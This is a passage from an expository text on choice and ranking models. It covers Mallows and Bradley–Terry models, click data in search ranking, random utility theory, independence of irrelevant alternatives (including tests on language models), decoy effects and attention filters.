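| C, B, A | 20 | 20 | 24 | 64 |

Counting wins gives the same order, since A won 44 comparisons, B won 30 and C won 16. Ten alternatives have 3.6 million possible orders, and finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard in general. Hüllermeier and colleagues point out that this difficulty matters less in label ranking, where the number of labels is usually small.

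Unlike the Kemeny ranking, the Mallows model includes an assumption about how the 26 conflicting answers arose. The model, which goes back to the statistician Colin Mallows in 1957, treats observed rankings as noisy copies of a central one. The probability of a ranking is proportional to qᵈ, where d is its Kendall distance from the central ranking and q is a number between 0 and 1. Nearly everyone reports the central ranking when q is close to 0, and all rankings are equally likely when q is 1.

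For three alternatives with central ranking A, B, C and q = 0.5, the weights are:

| Ranking | Distance | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0.38 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.125 | 0.05 |

Given a set of complete rankings, the most probable central ranking is the Kemeny ranking, the one with the smallest total distance from them. The 90 comparisons are single pairs, but we can still fit the model if we treat each answer as coming from a newly drawn ranking. The best-fitting value of q is then about 0.47. With this value, the model predicts 20.5 wins in 30 for A over B and for B over C, and 23.5 for A over C. The observed numbers were 20, 20 and 24.

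This fits nearly as well as the probit model did, without any utilities, but the fit depends on A having beaten B about as often as B beat C. In the Mallows model, any two neighbours in the central ranking have the same chance of appearing in the right order, 1/(1 + q). If A had beaten B 29 times and B had beaten C only 16 times, no single q would have fitted both results. Models that give each alternative its own utility can fit both because the gaps between utilities can differ. One such model is Plackett–Luce, which builds a ranking by choosing first place, then second, and so on.

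### Clicks as revealed preferences

Most data for ranking search results come from clicks, because people seldom volunteer ratings. Users apparently click on the most promising links they see, however good or bad the list is, so a click should not be counted as a vote for a page. Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, supports this with records from an earlier search engine that tried three ranking methods. People who judged the results found that the methods differed substantially in quality, but the average position of the clicked links was almost the same for all three, between 6.0 and 6.3.

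Joachims therefore treats clicks as comparisons. Suppose a user clicks on links 1, 3 and 7. If she read the list from the top, she saw link 2 and skipped it before clicking on link 3, so she probably prefers 3 to 2. Similarly, she probably prefers 7 to 2, 4, 5 and 6. The click on link 1 gives no comparison, because there was no link above it to skip. The links she probably saw play the same role as the bundles a buyer could have afforded in Samuelson's test.

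The soft-margin method used to find weights for the jackets can also train a linear scoring function on these comparisons. Joachims reports that after only a couple of hundred training examples, his version, the ranking SVM, ordered results for a particular group of users better than Google did at the time.

Every comparison obtained this way favours a lower link over a higher one, so a learner given each link's old position could satisfy all of them by reversing the list. To prevent this, the learner needs features that describe the pages themselves, or additional evidence in favour of the links that were already in the right place.

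### Do people click on what they prefer?

Joachims, Granka and colleagues tested this interpretation in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005) by tracking students' eyes as they used Google to answer ten questions. Separate judges then ordered the same results by how promising they looked, without knowing Google's order. The comparisons from clicks matched the judges' strict preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% agreement between two judges.

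The students usually scanned downwards, but didn't look at every link above the one they clicked. Before they clicked the fifth link, the eye tracker had recorded a look at the third link 82% of the time and at the first only 55%. Some of the gap is measurement error, since the tracker also missed about 9% of looks at the first link before students clicked on it. Even so, some of the links that Joachims's rule counts as rejected were probably never seen.

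In a second phase with 22 other students, Joachims and colleagues secretly swapped Google's top two results for some of them and reversed the whole list for others. None of the students suspected anything. The table covers the students who saw the normal or the swapped order, and shows how often they clicked on exactly one of the top two links:

| Order shown | Link the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
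|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

The better link received 34 of the 36 single clicks when it was on top, but only 9 of 24 when it was in second place. Attention can't explain much of this difference, because eye tracking in the first phase showed that students looked at the top two links about equally often. Joachims and colleagues conclude that users trust the search engine's order. The numbers are small and come from students at one university, but the swap strengthens the case because the bias persisted when Google's own first choice was in second place.

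The quality of the whole list also affected clicks. When the list was reversed, students clicked on links that the judges considered worse on average. This is another reason not to treat a click as a grade. The comparison rule was more reliable, matching the judges' preferences 83% of the time on reversed lists.

Such accuracy figures can easily mislead. Another rule, which assumes that a user prefers a clicked link to the unclicked link just below it, agreed with the judges 84% of the time in the first phase, slightly more than Joachims's rule. But it would have been right 62% of the time even if users had blindly clicked the first result every time, because Google had usually put the better link first. On reversed lists, the rule's accuracy fell to 70%.

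### Correcting for position

Comparing a click only with skipped links discards most of the data. A common alternative keeps all the clicks and weights each one by the inverse of the probability that a user looks at the clicked link's position. Suppose 1,000 people open a page with link P in first place and link Q in fifth. If 80% of them look at P and 20% look at Q, a click on P counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 clicks and a click on Q counts as 1/0.2 = 5. With 120 clicks on P and 40 on Q, the weighted totals are 150 and 200. Q is the more attractive link, since 20% of the people who looked at it clicked, compared with 15% for P.

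The weights are correct on average only if a click depends separately on whether the user looks at a link and whether she likes what she sees. Trust in the search engine breaks that assumption. The students looked at the top two links about equally often, so weights based on looking would not remove most of the first link's advantage.

A search engine can estimate the effect of position from clicks instead, by swapping links at random and comparing how often people click on the same link in each position. If people are twice as likely to click on any given link when it is first, halving the weight of clicks on the first link corrects for both attention and trust. But trust may lead people to click on bad links at the top that they would never choose further down. Then one weight per position isn't enough, and the search engine also has to estimate how many clicks a bad link would get at the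 top and subtract them.

The weights are also less reliable at low positions. If only 1% of users look at a position, each click there counts as 100, so a few accidental clicks can move a page a long way up the list. Capping the weights makes the results more stable but brings back some of the bias. No weight can help a page that nobody sees, because it gets no clicks to multiply. The search engine has to show such a page to some users before it can learn whether they prefer it.

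## How do random utility models treat inconsistent choices?

Random utility models treat the ten choices of B over A as evidence of how close the two alternatives are. In these models, the chooser picks the alternative whose utility plus a random term is highest. One example is the probit model, which measured the gaps in Alice's utility by how often she erred.

### Thurstone's scale

The idea of random utility comes from the psychology of perception. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone considered how people compare weights, shades of grey or samples of handwriting. An observer gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions. Thurstone concluded that the impression a sample makes fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer prefers whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment.

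With normally distributed fluctuations, the gap between the typical values S₁ and S₂ is

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two fluctuations, and r is the correlation between them. x₁₂ comes from a table of the normal curve and is 0 if sample 1 wins half the time, 0.43 if it wins two-thirds of the time, and 0.84 if it wins 80% of the time.

The full law has too many unknowns to solve. If each pair can have its own r, every new comparison adds another unknown. Even with one r for all pairs, Thurstone calculated that a solution requires at least five samples. Three alternatives are therefore too few for anything more general than his simplest version, Case V, which sets r to zero and makes all the σs equal, so that S₁ − S₂ = 1.41x₁₂ in units of σ. For the 90 comparisons, Case V is the earlier probit model in different units. A gap of 0.43 times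 the noise in a comparison is 0.61 times the noise in each utility.

For a single observer, Thurstone thought of the scale as an artificial construct and spaced it so that the fluctuations come out normal, so he didn't consider normality an assumption. He pointed out that this can still fail, because the same spacing has to make the fluctuations normal for every sample. For a group of judges who each answer once, he did call normality an assumption, and a safe one only if the group isn't split by prejudices about particular samples.

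### From Gumbel noise to the logit formula

Normal noise gives no simple formula for choice probabilities on menus of three or more alternatives, but Gumbel noise does. A standard Gumbel term is below x with probability exp(−e⁻ˣ), and its distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail. Suppose each alternative i has a utility uᵢ plus an independent standard Gumbel term. The worth of alternative i is defined as wᵢ = exp(uᵢ), and W is the total worth of the menu.

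1. The noisy utility of alternative i is below x with probability exp(−wᵢe⁻ˣ).
2. The noise terms are independent, so all the noisy utilities are below x with probability exp(−We⁻ˣ), the product of the separate probabilities. The density of the highest one is therefore We⁻ˣ exp(−We⁻ˣ).
3. The density for i having noisy utility x while all the others are lower is wᵢe⁻ˣ exp(−We⁻ˣ).
4. At every x, the density in step 3 is wᵢ/W times the density in step 2. The chooser therefore takes i with probability wᵢ/W.

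This is the logit formula. Researchers also apply it to whole courses of action, under the name Boltzmann choice. For a menu of two options, it becomes the Bradley–Terry model, in which i beats j with probability wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ). The model is named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already applied it to chess in 1929, though some texts credit Bradley and Terry with that application. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes the 1952 paper as an independent rediscovery.

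A 1967 argument for why noise might follow a Gumbel distribution starts from the assumption that an impression results from a large number of small stimuli. If the impression is their average, the noise is normal and Thurstone's model follows. If it is the strongest of them, the noise is Gumbel for most common kinds of stimulus, and the Bradley–Terry model follows. It is hard to see how anyone would check which account is true of a shopper, and the Bradley–Terry model is probably popular more because its formula is simple.

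### Worths of 4, 2 and 1

The Bradley–Terry model fits the 90 comparisons exactly if A has a worth of 4, B of 2 and C of 1:

| Menu | Probability that the first wins | Predicted wins in 30 | Observed wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 4/(4 + 2) = 0.67 | 20 | 20 |
| B or C | 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67 | 20 | 20 |
| A or C | 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80 | 24 | 24 |

The model requires odds to multiply. A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, so A must beat C at 4 to 1. The recorded odds are exactly 4 to 1, but the probit model's prediction of 24.1 wins for A over C was nearly as accurate, so the record is no reason to prefer one model to the other. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two usually fit about equally well.

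When the number of comparisons for each pair is fixed, the estimated worths depend only on each alternative's total wins, here 44, 30 and 16. These totals would be the same if A and B had each won 15 of their 30 comparisons, B and C had done the same, and A had beaten C 29 times. The best-fitting worths would still be 4, 2 and 1, but their predictions of 20, 20 and 24 would be far from the actual 15, 15 and 29. An analyst can't detect this misfit from the worths alone and has to compare the predictions with the counts for each pair.

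There may also be no best-fitting worths. If A had won all 60 of its comparisons, raising its worth would always improve the fit.

### Larger menus and whole rankings

In 1959 Duncan Luce, the psychologist behind the just noticeable difference model, derived the same formula without mentioning noise. His choice axiom requires that when some alternatives leave a menu, the probabilities of the remaining ones keep their proportions and are scaled up to sum to 1. Hamilton and colleagues give a short proof that this is equivalent to having worths, using the probabilities from the full menu as the worths.

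Nobody in the record chose from all three alternatives at once, but the axiom still predicts that A would receive 4/7 of such choices, or 57%, B 29%, and C 14%.

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings. It fills first place by the logit formula, removes the winner, fills second place from what is left, and so on. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 0.38. Sorting the alternatives by their noisy utilities gives the same probabilities if the noise is Gumbel. Here is how the model compares with the Mallows model at q = 0.5:

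| Ranking | Plackett–Luce | Mallows |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| A, C, B | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| B, A, C | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| B, C, A | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| C, A, B | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C, B, A | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The models differ only when B is ranked first. In Plackett–Luce, the odds of A over C are then 4 to 1, as they are in any other menu. In the Mallows model they are 2 to 1, because the ranking B, C, A is only one swap further from the central ranking than B, A, C.

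Separate worths for each alternative don't help predict demand for a new one. Daniel McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972) made utility depend on features instead. Take the four jackets from earlier, with utilities of 0.8 × warmth + 0.6 × looks. If the noise were standard Gumbel, 47% of choices would go to the parka, 26% to the blazer, 17% to the raincoat and 10% to the fleece. If a new jacket with scores of (3, 3) were added, its utility would be 4.2, and the formula would predict a 41% share of choices before anyone had chosen it.

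### What the numbers mean

Random utility models measure differences in utility in units of the noise. The logit formula often includes a scale parameter μ, so that an alternative with utility u has worth exp(μu), and a larger μ means less noise. Michel Bierlaire's lecture note *Derivation of the logit model* explains that the data determine only the products of μ and the feature weights, so analysts usually set μ to 1. Suppose Ann chooses A over C 80% of the time and Ben does so 67% of the time. These frequencies alone don't show whether Ben cares less about the difference or cares just as much but chooses less carefully.

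Bierlaire warns that the scale μ still exists even though it can't be estimated, which matters when someone applies the model in a new context. If shoppers choose half as precisely in a busy shop as in a survey, an alternative chosen in 80% of the survey's comparisons will be chosen in only 67% of the shop's. Ratios of weights are safer because μ cancels out. The jacket shopper's weights of 0.8 for warmth and 0.6 for looks imply that three extra points of warmth are worth four points of looks, however noisy her choices are.

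The measurements also depend on the shape of the noise. The next table fits three kinds of independent noise to the 90 comparisons. The third is the Gumbel curve reversed, with its longer tail downwards. (Hamilton and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula from exponentially distributed strengths, which amounts to the same thing.)

| Noise | Gap between A and B, in standard deviations of the noise | Share of choices for A from the full menu |
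|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.54 | 57% |
| Normal | 0.61 | 59% |
| Reversed Gumbel | 0.54 | 61% |

All three match the observed counts to within a fraction of one answer, so no test on these pairs could distinguish them. They differ more when choices are lopsided. If a fourth alternative beat A 99% of the time, the utility gap between it and A would be 6.6 times the gap between A and B under Gumbel noise, but 5.4 times under normal noise.

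A random utility model need not specify a noise distribution. It can assume only that the probability of choosing x over y rises with u(x) − u(y), along the same unknown curve for every pair. A was chosen over B 67% of the time, and B over C equally often, so those two utility gaps must be equal and the gap between A and C must be twice as large. A was chosen over C 80% of the time, which gives a second point on the curve. With enough alternatives, a learner could trace the whole curve and recover the utilities up to a shift and a change of scale.

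*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) uses this approach to train language models on people's comparisons of answers, a task for which developers usually assume Bradley–Terry. Kallus proves that the utilities can be recovered in this sense if questions have at least three possible answers and the comparisons cover a rich enough range of gaps. He also ran 1,000 simulations with 1,000 comparisons each. When the true noise was logistic, as Bradley–Terry implies, all the methods did well. As he moved the noise further from that shape, the standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), got steadily worse, while a method that estimated the curve from the data did best throughout.

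Kallus chose these departures from the logistic distribution himself, so the simulation shows how much harm a wrong noise distribution can do, but not how far real people's noise is from logistic. His method also works only if the same curve applies to every comparison. If people answer questions about long texts more carelessly than questions about short ones, no single curve will fit all the comparisons.

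Random utility models can't distinguish slips from real changes in what the chooser wants, whatever noise distribution they use. An error that favours A every time raises A's estimated utility instead of being counted as noise.

### Red buses and blue buses

Under the logit formula, the odds between two alternatives are the ratio of their worths, regardless of what other alternatives are available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). McFadden's well-known example shows where it goes wrong. Half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Commuters don't care about the colour, so all three options have the same worth, and the formula predicts that the car's share will fall from a half to a third. A more sensible prediction is that half will still drive and a quarter will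 take each bus.

Pairwise data wouldn't have revealed the problem, since each option wins half of its comparisons and equal worths fit perfectly. Indiana University's *Random Utility Models 2* presents the buses alongside an older example by Debreu, in which even pairwise choices conflict with the formula. Someone is equally likely to choose a trip to Rome or a trip to Paris, but she almost always chooses Paris plus one dollar over Paris alone. Rome and Paris therefore have equal worth, so if Paris plus a dollar has 99 times the worth of Paris, it also has 99 times the worth of Rome. The formula then predicts that one extra dollar would make her almost always choose Paris over Rome.

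The formula fails here because it assumes independent noise. When parking is scarce, for example, the red bus and the blue bus both seem more attractive. Thurstone's r stood for this kind of correlation, and he set it to zero to make the arithmetic manageable. Economists have proposed three main ways to include it again.

Nested logit groups similar alternatives. In his lecture *Nested logit*, Bierlaire puts the buses in one nest, with a scale μ_b for the choice between them and a scale μ for the choice between car and bus. The probability of driving is then 1/(1 + 2^(μ/μ_b)). If the two scales are equal, it is 1/3, as before. If commuters' choices between car and bus are much noisier than their choices between buses, μ/μ_b approaches zero and the probability approaches 1/2. At μ/μ_b = 0.5, it is 41%. The analyst has to choose the nests, and IIA still holds between alternatives in the same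 nest.

Probit models with correlated normal noise don't require nests. *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* (Wise and Hausman, 1978) called IIA "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and offered a practical way to estimate such a model. If the noise terms of the two buses have a correlation of 0.9 and the car's noise is independent, the car keeps 45% of commuters. But these models have the same problem Thurstone faced, since ten alternatives have 45 correlations and the data may not determine them all.

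Mixed logit lets the weights in the utility function vary between people or occasions. Suppose the car is worth 99 times as much as either bus to half the commuters, and either bus is worth 99 times as much as the car to the other half. Each commuter's choices obey IIA. After the blue bus arrives, the first group drives 98% of the time and the second 0.5%, so the car's overall share is 49%. Mixed logit and probit probabilities usually have no exact formula, so programs such as Stata estimate them by averaging over simulated draws.

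### Does any distribution over rankings fit?

All these models are special cases of a more general one. Each draw of the noise puts the alternatives in some order, so with finitely many alternatives and no ties, a random utility model amounts to a probability distribution over rankings. The economists Henry Block and Jacob Marschak looked for conditions that choice frequencies must satisfy if any such distribution lies behind them. Let ρ(x, M) be the probability that the chooser takes x from menu M. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) gives the Block–Marschak polynomial as

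BM(x, M) = the sum of (−1)ᵏ ρ(x, N) over all menus N that contain M,

where k is the number of alternatives that N has and M doesn't. If the choices come from a distribution over rankings, this is the probability that x ranks above everything else in M and below everything outside M. It therefore can't be negative. Block and Marschak established this around 1960. In 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse, as *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) recounts: if no polynomial is negative, some distribution over rankings fits the data.

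Take x = A and M = {A, B} in the running example, and suppose A's share of the full menu really is 57%. The polynomial is 0.67 − 0.57 = 0.10, which is the probability of the ranking C, A, B in the Plackett–Luce table. If A's share were 75%, the polynomial would be −0.08 and no random utility model would fit, whatever its noise. With three alternatives the whole test comes down to this: adding an option must never make another one more popular. (People do sometimes choose that way, and explaining it takes a different kind of model.)

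The test needs choice frequencies from every menu, which for ten alternatives means 1,013 menus and 5,120 polynomials to compute. A condition that McFadden and Marcel Richter published in 1990 also works when some menus are missing. For any list of observed choices, including lists with repeats, the frequencies must not add up to more than the largest number of those choices that a single ranking could satisfy. For example, a single ranking can place A above B, B above C or C above A, but at most two of these at once, so their frequencies must not add up to more than 2. The 90 comparisons meet this condition, with a total of 0.67 + 0.67 + 0.20 = 1.53. Traveller 4's inconsistent probabilities violated it because they added up to 2.3.

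*Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) notes that the condition generally involves infinitely many inequalities, many of them redundant. For data that consist only of pairwise choices, *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022) describes a manageable set of conditions as out of reach because a related problem is NP-hard.

The general model's predictions are also much less precise. The 90 comparisons are consistent with distributions over rankings in which A is chosen from the full menu anywhere from 47% to 67% of the time. Narrowing this range to 57% requires assuming IIA.

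Even complete data on how often each alternative is chosen from every menu may not identify the distribution of preferences. Suppose half of a population ranks four alternatives A, B, C, D and the other half ranks them B, A, D, C. In a second population, half rank them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. The two populations choose with the same frequencies on every menu, yet people who like A best prefer C to D in the first population and D to C in the second. Even unlimited choice data can't distinguish the two populations unless it shows which choices came from the same person.

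### Testing IIA on language models

Because so much depends on IIA, researchers would like to test it before relying on it. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that reliably detecting every kind of departure from IIA requires a number of observations that grows exponentially with the number of alternatives. Researchers can still feasibly test for a particular kind of departure, such as a change in the odds when a clearly inferior option is added to the menu.

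*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) applies a random utility model to twelve language models. A language model computes a score for every possible next piece of text, and a program then draws one at random with probabilities given by the logit formula. This is exactly a random utility model with Gumbel noise, where the scores are the utilities and a setting called temperature controls the amount of noise. Buchanan and Foster could read the scores directly for seven of the models. For the other five, they relied mostly on repeated choices, as they would have with people.

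Each question offered two investment portfolios, described by their expected return and standard deviation, and asked for a one-letter answer. IIA holds automatically among the answers to a single question, because the logit formula generates them. It can still fail between questions, since a longer menu is a different text and may change all the scores. Buchanan and Foster therefore added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others, and measured how far the odds between the original two moved. Their index is 2/(1 + F), where F is the factor by which the odds change in either direction, so a score of 1 means no change. The last column below converts the average scores back into factors, which is only approximate:

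| Model | IIA index | Implied change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.122 | 15-fold |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 5.6-fold |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 3-fold |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 1.5-fold |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.920 | 1.2-fold |

The order of the models' preferences was much more stable than the strength of those preferences. Every model favoured a portfolio that was better on both counts, and eleven of the twelve passed at least 95% of the transitivity checks. All twelve were risk-averse, although their estimated aversion varied almost fourfold. These estimates are ratios of weights, so they don't depend on how noisy each model's choices were.

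Buchanan and Foster suspect that the IIA failures share a cause with position bias, because many of the models chose one letter much more often than the other when both portfolios were identical. They corrected for this bias by repeating each question with the portfolios in different positions. They describe the two problems as strongly related, but the correlation between the two scores across their twelve models is only about 0.24. Gemma 2 chose fairly evenly between identical portfolios and still scored 0.327 on IIA.

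Differences in scale also complicate the comparison between models. An extra percentage point of expected return moved the log odds by 1.48 for Gemma 4 but by only 0.04 for Llama 3.1 (8B), whose choices were much closer to random. The same change in utility therefore lowers Gemma's IIA score far more. Dividing each model's shift in log odds by its scale shows that the inferior portfolio changed Gemma's valuation by the equivalent of about 2 percentage points of return and Llama's by about 4. By this measure, the irrelevant option affected Llama more, even though Llama had the best IIA score and Gemma the worst.

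## What if the choice depends on what else is on offer?

In a random utility model, people may choose other options over a given option, but those options can't change what it is worth to them. The model therefore rules out some real behavior, such as choosing a car more often when a worse car is shown next to it. People who choose several options from a menu are a good place to start, because the conditions on their choices show how much those choices can depend on the menu when utilities are fixed.

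### Keeping more than one alternative

When a shopper keeps two jackets, a small discount can show whether she likes them equally or can't compare them. Suppose she keeps a parka and a blazer, and the shop then adds an identical parka for 5 euros less. If she liked the first two equally, she should prefer the cheaper parka to both and keep only that one. If she couldn't weigh warmth against looks, the discount probably won't help her choose, so she will keep both the cheaper parka and the blazer.

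Benavoli and Azzimonti list three conditions for consistent choices of this kind. The examples below use the three jackets from the UTA method: a warm one that scores 5 for warmth and 1 for looks, a smart one that scores 1 and 5, and an all-rounder that scores 3 and 3.

| Condition | What it requires | Choices that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Chernoff | Whatever she keeps from a menu, she also keeps from any smaller menu that contains it | She keeps the all-rounder from all three, but not when the warm jacket is its only rival |
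| Expansion | Whatever she keeps from each of two menus, she also keeps from the two combined | She keeps the all-rounder against the warm jacket and against the smart one, but not from all three |
| Aizerman | When rejected alternatives disappear, she doesn't keep anything new | She keeps only the warm jacket from all three, but without the smart one she also keeps the all-rounder |

The choices in the last row are plausible. They arise if she prefers the warm jacket to the smart one and the smart one to the all-rounder, but can't decide between the warm one and the all-rounder. She then rejects the all-rounder only when the smart jacket is also on offer.

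### Several utilities in one chooser

In 1985 the economist Hervé Moulin showed which of these conditions allow several utilities to explain a person's choices from a finite set. Her choices satisfy all three if and only if there is a list of utility functions for which she keeps exactly the undominated alternatives, meaning those that no single rival on the menu beats on every utility. They satisfy Chernoff and Aizerman if and only if there is a list for which she keeps exactly the alternatives that are best on at least one utility.

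If the two utilities are warmth and looks, no jacket beats another on both, so a shopper who keeps every undominated jacket keeps all three. A shopper who keeps only the best jacket on each utility rejects the all-rounder, which is best on neither. But she keeps it when the only other option is the warm jacket, because it looks better, and when the only other option is the smart one, because it is warmer. Her choices violate Expansion, which Moulin's second result doesn't require.

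A learner that assumes the wrong rule will misread these rejections. If the shopper keeps every undominated jacket, rejecting the all-rounder means that a single other jacket beats it on every utility. If she keeps the best jacket on each utility, the all-rounder may lose to different jackets on different utilities, as it does here.

The 90 comparisons of A, B and C can't show whether the answers came from several utility functions, because each answer names only one alternative. If one person gave all the answers and followed different utility functions on different days, her choice frequencies would still fit a random utility model. Both of Moulin's rules satisfy the Chernoff condition, so neither can explain someone who chooses an alternative only when an extra option is also available.

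### The attraction effect

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, found such behaviour among 153 business students. The students chose between cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, each described by two attributes. The target was better on one attribute and the competitor on the other. Some menus included a decoy, which beat the competitor on one attribute but did not beat the target on either. In the beer question, the competitor scored 20 points higher on quality and the target cost 80 cents less. One decoy was no cheaper than the target and scored 10 points lower on quality.

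The share of students who chose car A over car B was 44% without a decoy and 66% with a decoy that resembled car A but was worse. This result covers one product and one type of decoy, and it compares different groups of students.

Huber and colleagues also asked 93 of the students to choose again two weeks later, without the decoys. The students switched between target and competitor 109 times, and 63% of these switches were from the target to the competitor. Overall, the target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. Huber and colleagues attribute the small difference partly to students repeating their earlier answers.

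No random utility model can produce an increase like the one for car A. A ranking that puts the target first among three also puts it first when the decoy is absent, so adding a decoy can't raise the target's share. This property is called regularity. Correlated noise, nests and varying weights don't remove this limit, because they only change how likely each ranking is. As late as 1977, Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not disproved.

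Huber and colleagues suggest several possible causes. The decoy stretched the range of beer quality from 20 points to 30, which may have made the competitor's lead seem smaller. Students may have assumed that every option on the menu was popular, so two similar options made that type look like a common choice. Or they may have relied on the one easy comparison, between target and decoy.

In 2014 two teams questioned how general the effect is. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it when numbers described every attribute, but usually not when people tasted a drink or saw a photo of a hotel room. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn mostly failed to produce it with pictures and verbal descriptions. Huber and colleagues replied that the effect depends on people noticing that the target is better than the decoy and not already having a firm preference between target and competitor. Itamar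 Simonson similarly argued that a study doesn't test the effect if people may not have noticed that the target was better than the decoy.

These replies defend the original experiments well but also narrow the claim, because real shoppers more often see the room itself than a rating of it. However, Landry and Webb (2019), in *Pairwise Attribute Normalization*, cite context effects in field data as well as in laboratories. The evidence seems to show that regularity sometimes fails, especially in questionnaires that describe options by numbers, but not that it usually fails.

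### Utilities that shift with the menu

One response is to let the utilities themselves depend on the menu. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, allow every alternative to change the utility of every other. The utility of x on menu M is

u(x, M) = the sum of uₓ𝓏 over all other alternatives z in M,

where uₓ𝓏 is the amount by which the presence of z raises or lowers the utility of x. The logit formula then turns these utilities into choice probabilities. The ordinary logit model is the special case in which z lowers the utility of every other alternative by the same amount. Adding z then leaves the odds between the others unchanged, so IIA holds.

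The decoy must affect the two cars differently to produce the attraction effect. The odds of choosing car A over car B rose from 0.79 to 1.94, a factor of about 2.5. The decoy therefore raised car A's utility relative to car B's by about 0.9, the natural logarithm of 2.5.

The model assumes that such effects add up, so the effect of two decoys together is the sum of their separate effects. This limits the number of parameters. With ten alternatives, the ordinary logit model has 9 parameters, this one has 89, and a model in which utilities vary freely from menu to menu has 4,097. Seshadri and colleagues can reduce the 89 further by describing each alternative with two short lists of numbers, one for how it affects others and one for how others affect it.

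If the choice depends on what else is on offer, it reveals only how attractive an alternative is alongside the others on that menu. For the 90 comparisons, the logit formula predicted that A would receive 57% of choices from the full menu, and the general random utility model allowed 47% to 67%. The context-dependent model fits the comparisons perfectly but allows A's share of choices from the full menu to be anything from 0 to 100%.

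Identifying the parameters therefore requires menus of different sizes, as Seshadri and colleagues prove. Their theorem guarantees that choices from all menus of two sizes are enough, except when the two sizes are pairs and the full set. For ten alternatives, the 165 menus that contain two or three alternatives are enough, whereas unrestricted utilities require 1,013 menus. With only three alternatives, the model has five parameters for five independent choice frequencies. Adding choices from the full menu would determine the parameters for A, B and C, but no such data could contradict the model.

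Seshadri and colleagues also used the model to test IIA by checking whether it fits significantly better than ordinary logit. They applied the test to surveys of 5,029 commutes and 3,157 shopping trips around San Francisco. It rejected IIA decisively, and the context-dependent model predicted held-out choices better than both logit and mixed logit. But nobody assigned the travellers' menus at random. People who could have driven probably differ in other ways from people who couldn't, and those differences may account for what looks like an effect of having the car on the menu.

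A failure of IIA also doesn't prove that utilities shift. Krause and Oosterhuis (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, give an example in which three items have fixed utilities of 3, 1 and 2. With one non-Gumbel noise distribution, the odds of choosing the first item over the second are 7.4 to 1 when only those two are offered and about 13 to 1 when the third is added. Both items still lose share to the third, as regularity requires. Their method for recommender systems accounts for the other items on the screen but keeps each user's utilities fixed.

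The question people are asked can also make their choices depend on the menu. In another data set that Seshadri and colleagues analysed, people saw three nature photographs and picked the one least like the other two. If the photos show a beach and two mountains, the beach is the right answer, but replacing one mountain with a second beach makes the remaining mountain the right answer. The context-dependent model again predicted best. But because every menu had three photos, many sets of parameters fitted equally well, and the researchers had to add a penalty on large parameter values to select one.

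### Choosing from part of the menu

A shopper may also leave the best option on the shelf because she never noticed it. Marketing researchers use the term "consideration set" for the alternatives a person considers. Without some restriction on this set, we can't infer anything about preferences from choices, because it is always possible that the shopper ignored everything she didn't buy.

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, impose one restriction on the chooser's consideration set, which is that it stays the same when an alternative she ignores becomes unavailable. They call a rule for forming consideration sets an attention filter if it has this property. Someone who reads only the first page of search results has an attention filter, because deleting a link on the second page doesn't change what she considers. So does someone who considers only the cheapest,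 the safest and the most fuel-efficient car. The chooser then takes the best alternative in her consideration set according to a complete and transitive preference.

Suppose she takes x from a menu, but takes something else once y is gone. If she had ignored y, her consideration set would not have changed, and neither would her choice. She must therefore have considered y, and because she took x, she prefers x to y. Here is an example with four laptops:

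| On offer | She buys |
|---|---|
| W, X, Z | W |
| W, Z | Z |
| W, X, Y | X |
| W, X | W |
| W, Y | Y |

Removing X from the first menu changes her purchase from W to Z, so she prefers W to X. Removing Y from the third changes her purchase from X to W, so she prefers X to Y. By transitivity she prefers W to Y, so she must have overlooked W when she bought Y from a menu of only those two laptops. Under Samuelson's method, we would have concluded from that purchase that she prefers Y to W. Masatlioglu and colleagues make the same criticism of proposals to judge people's welfare directly from their choices, without a model of how they choose.

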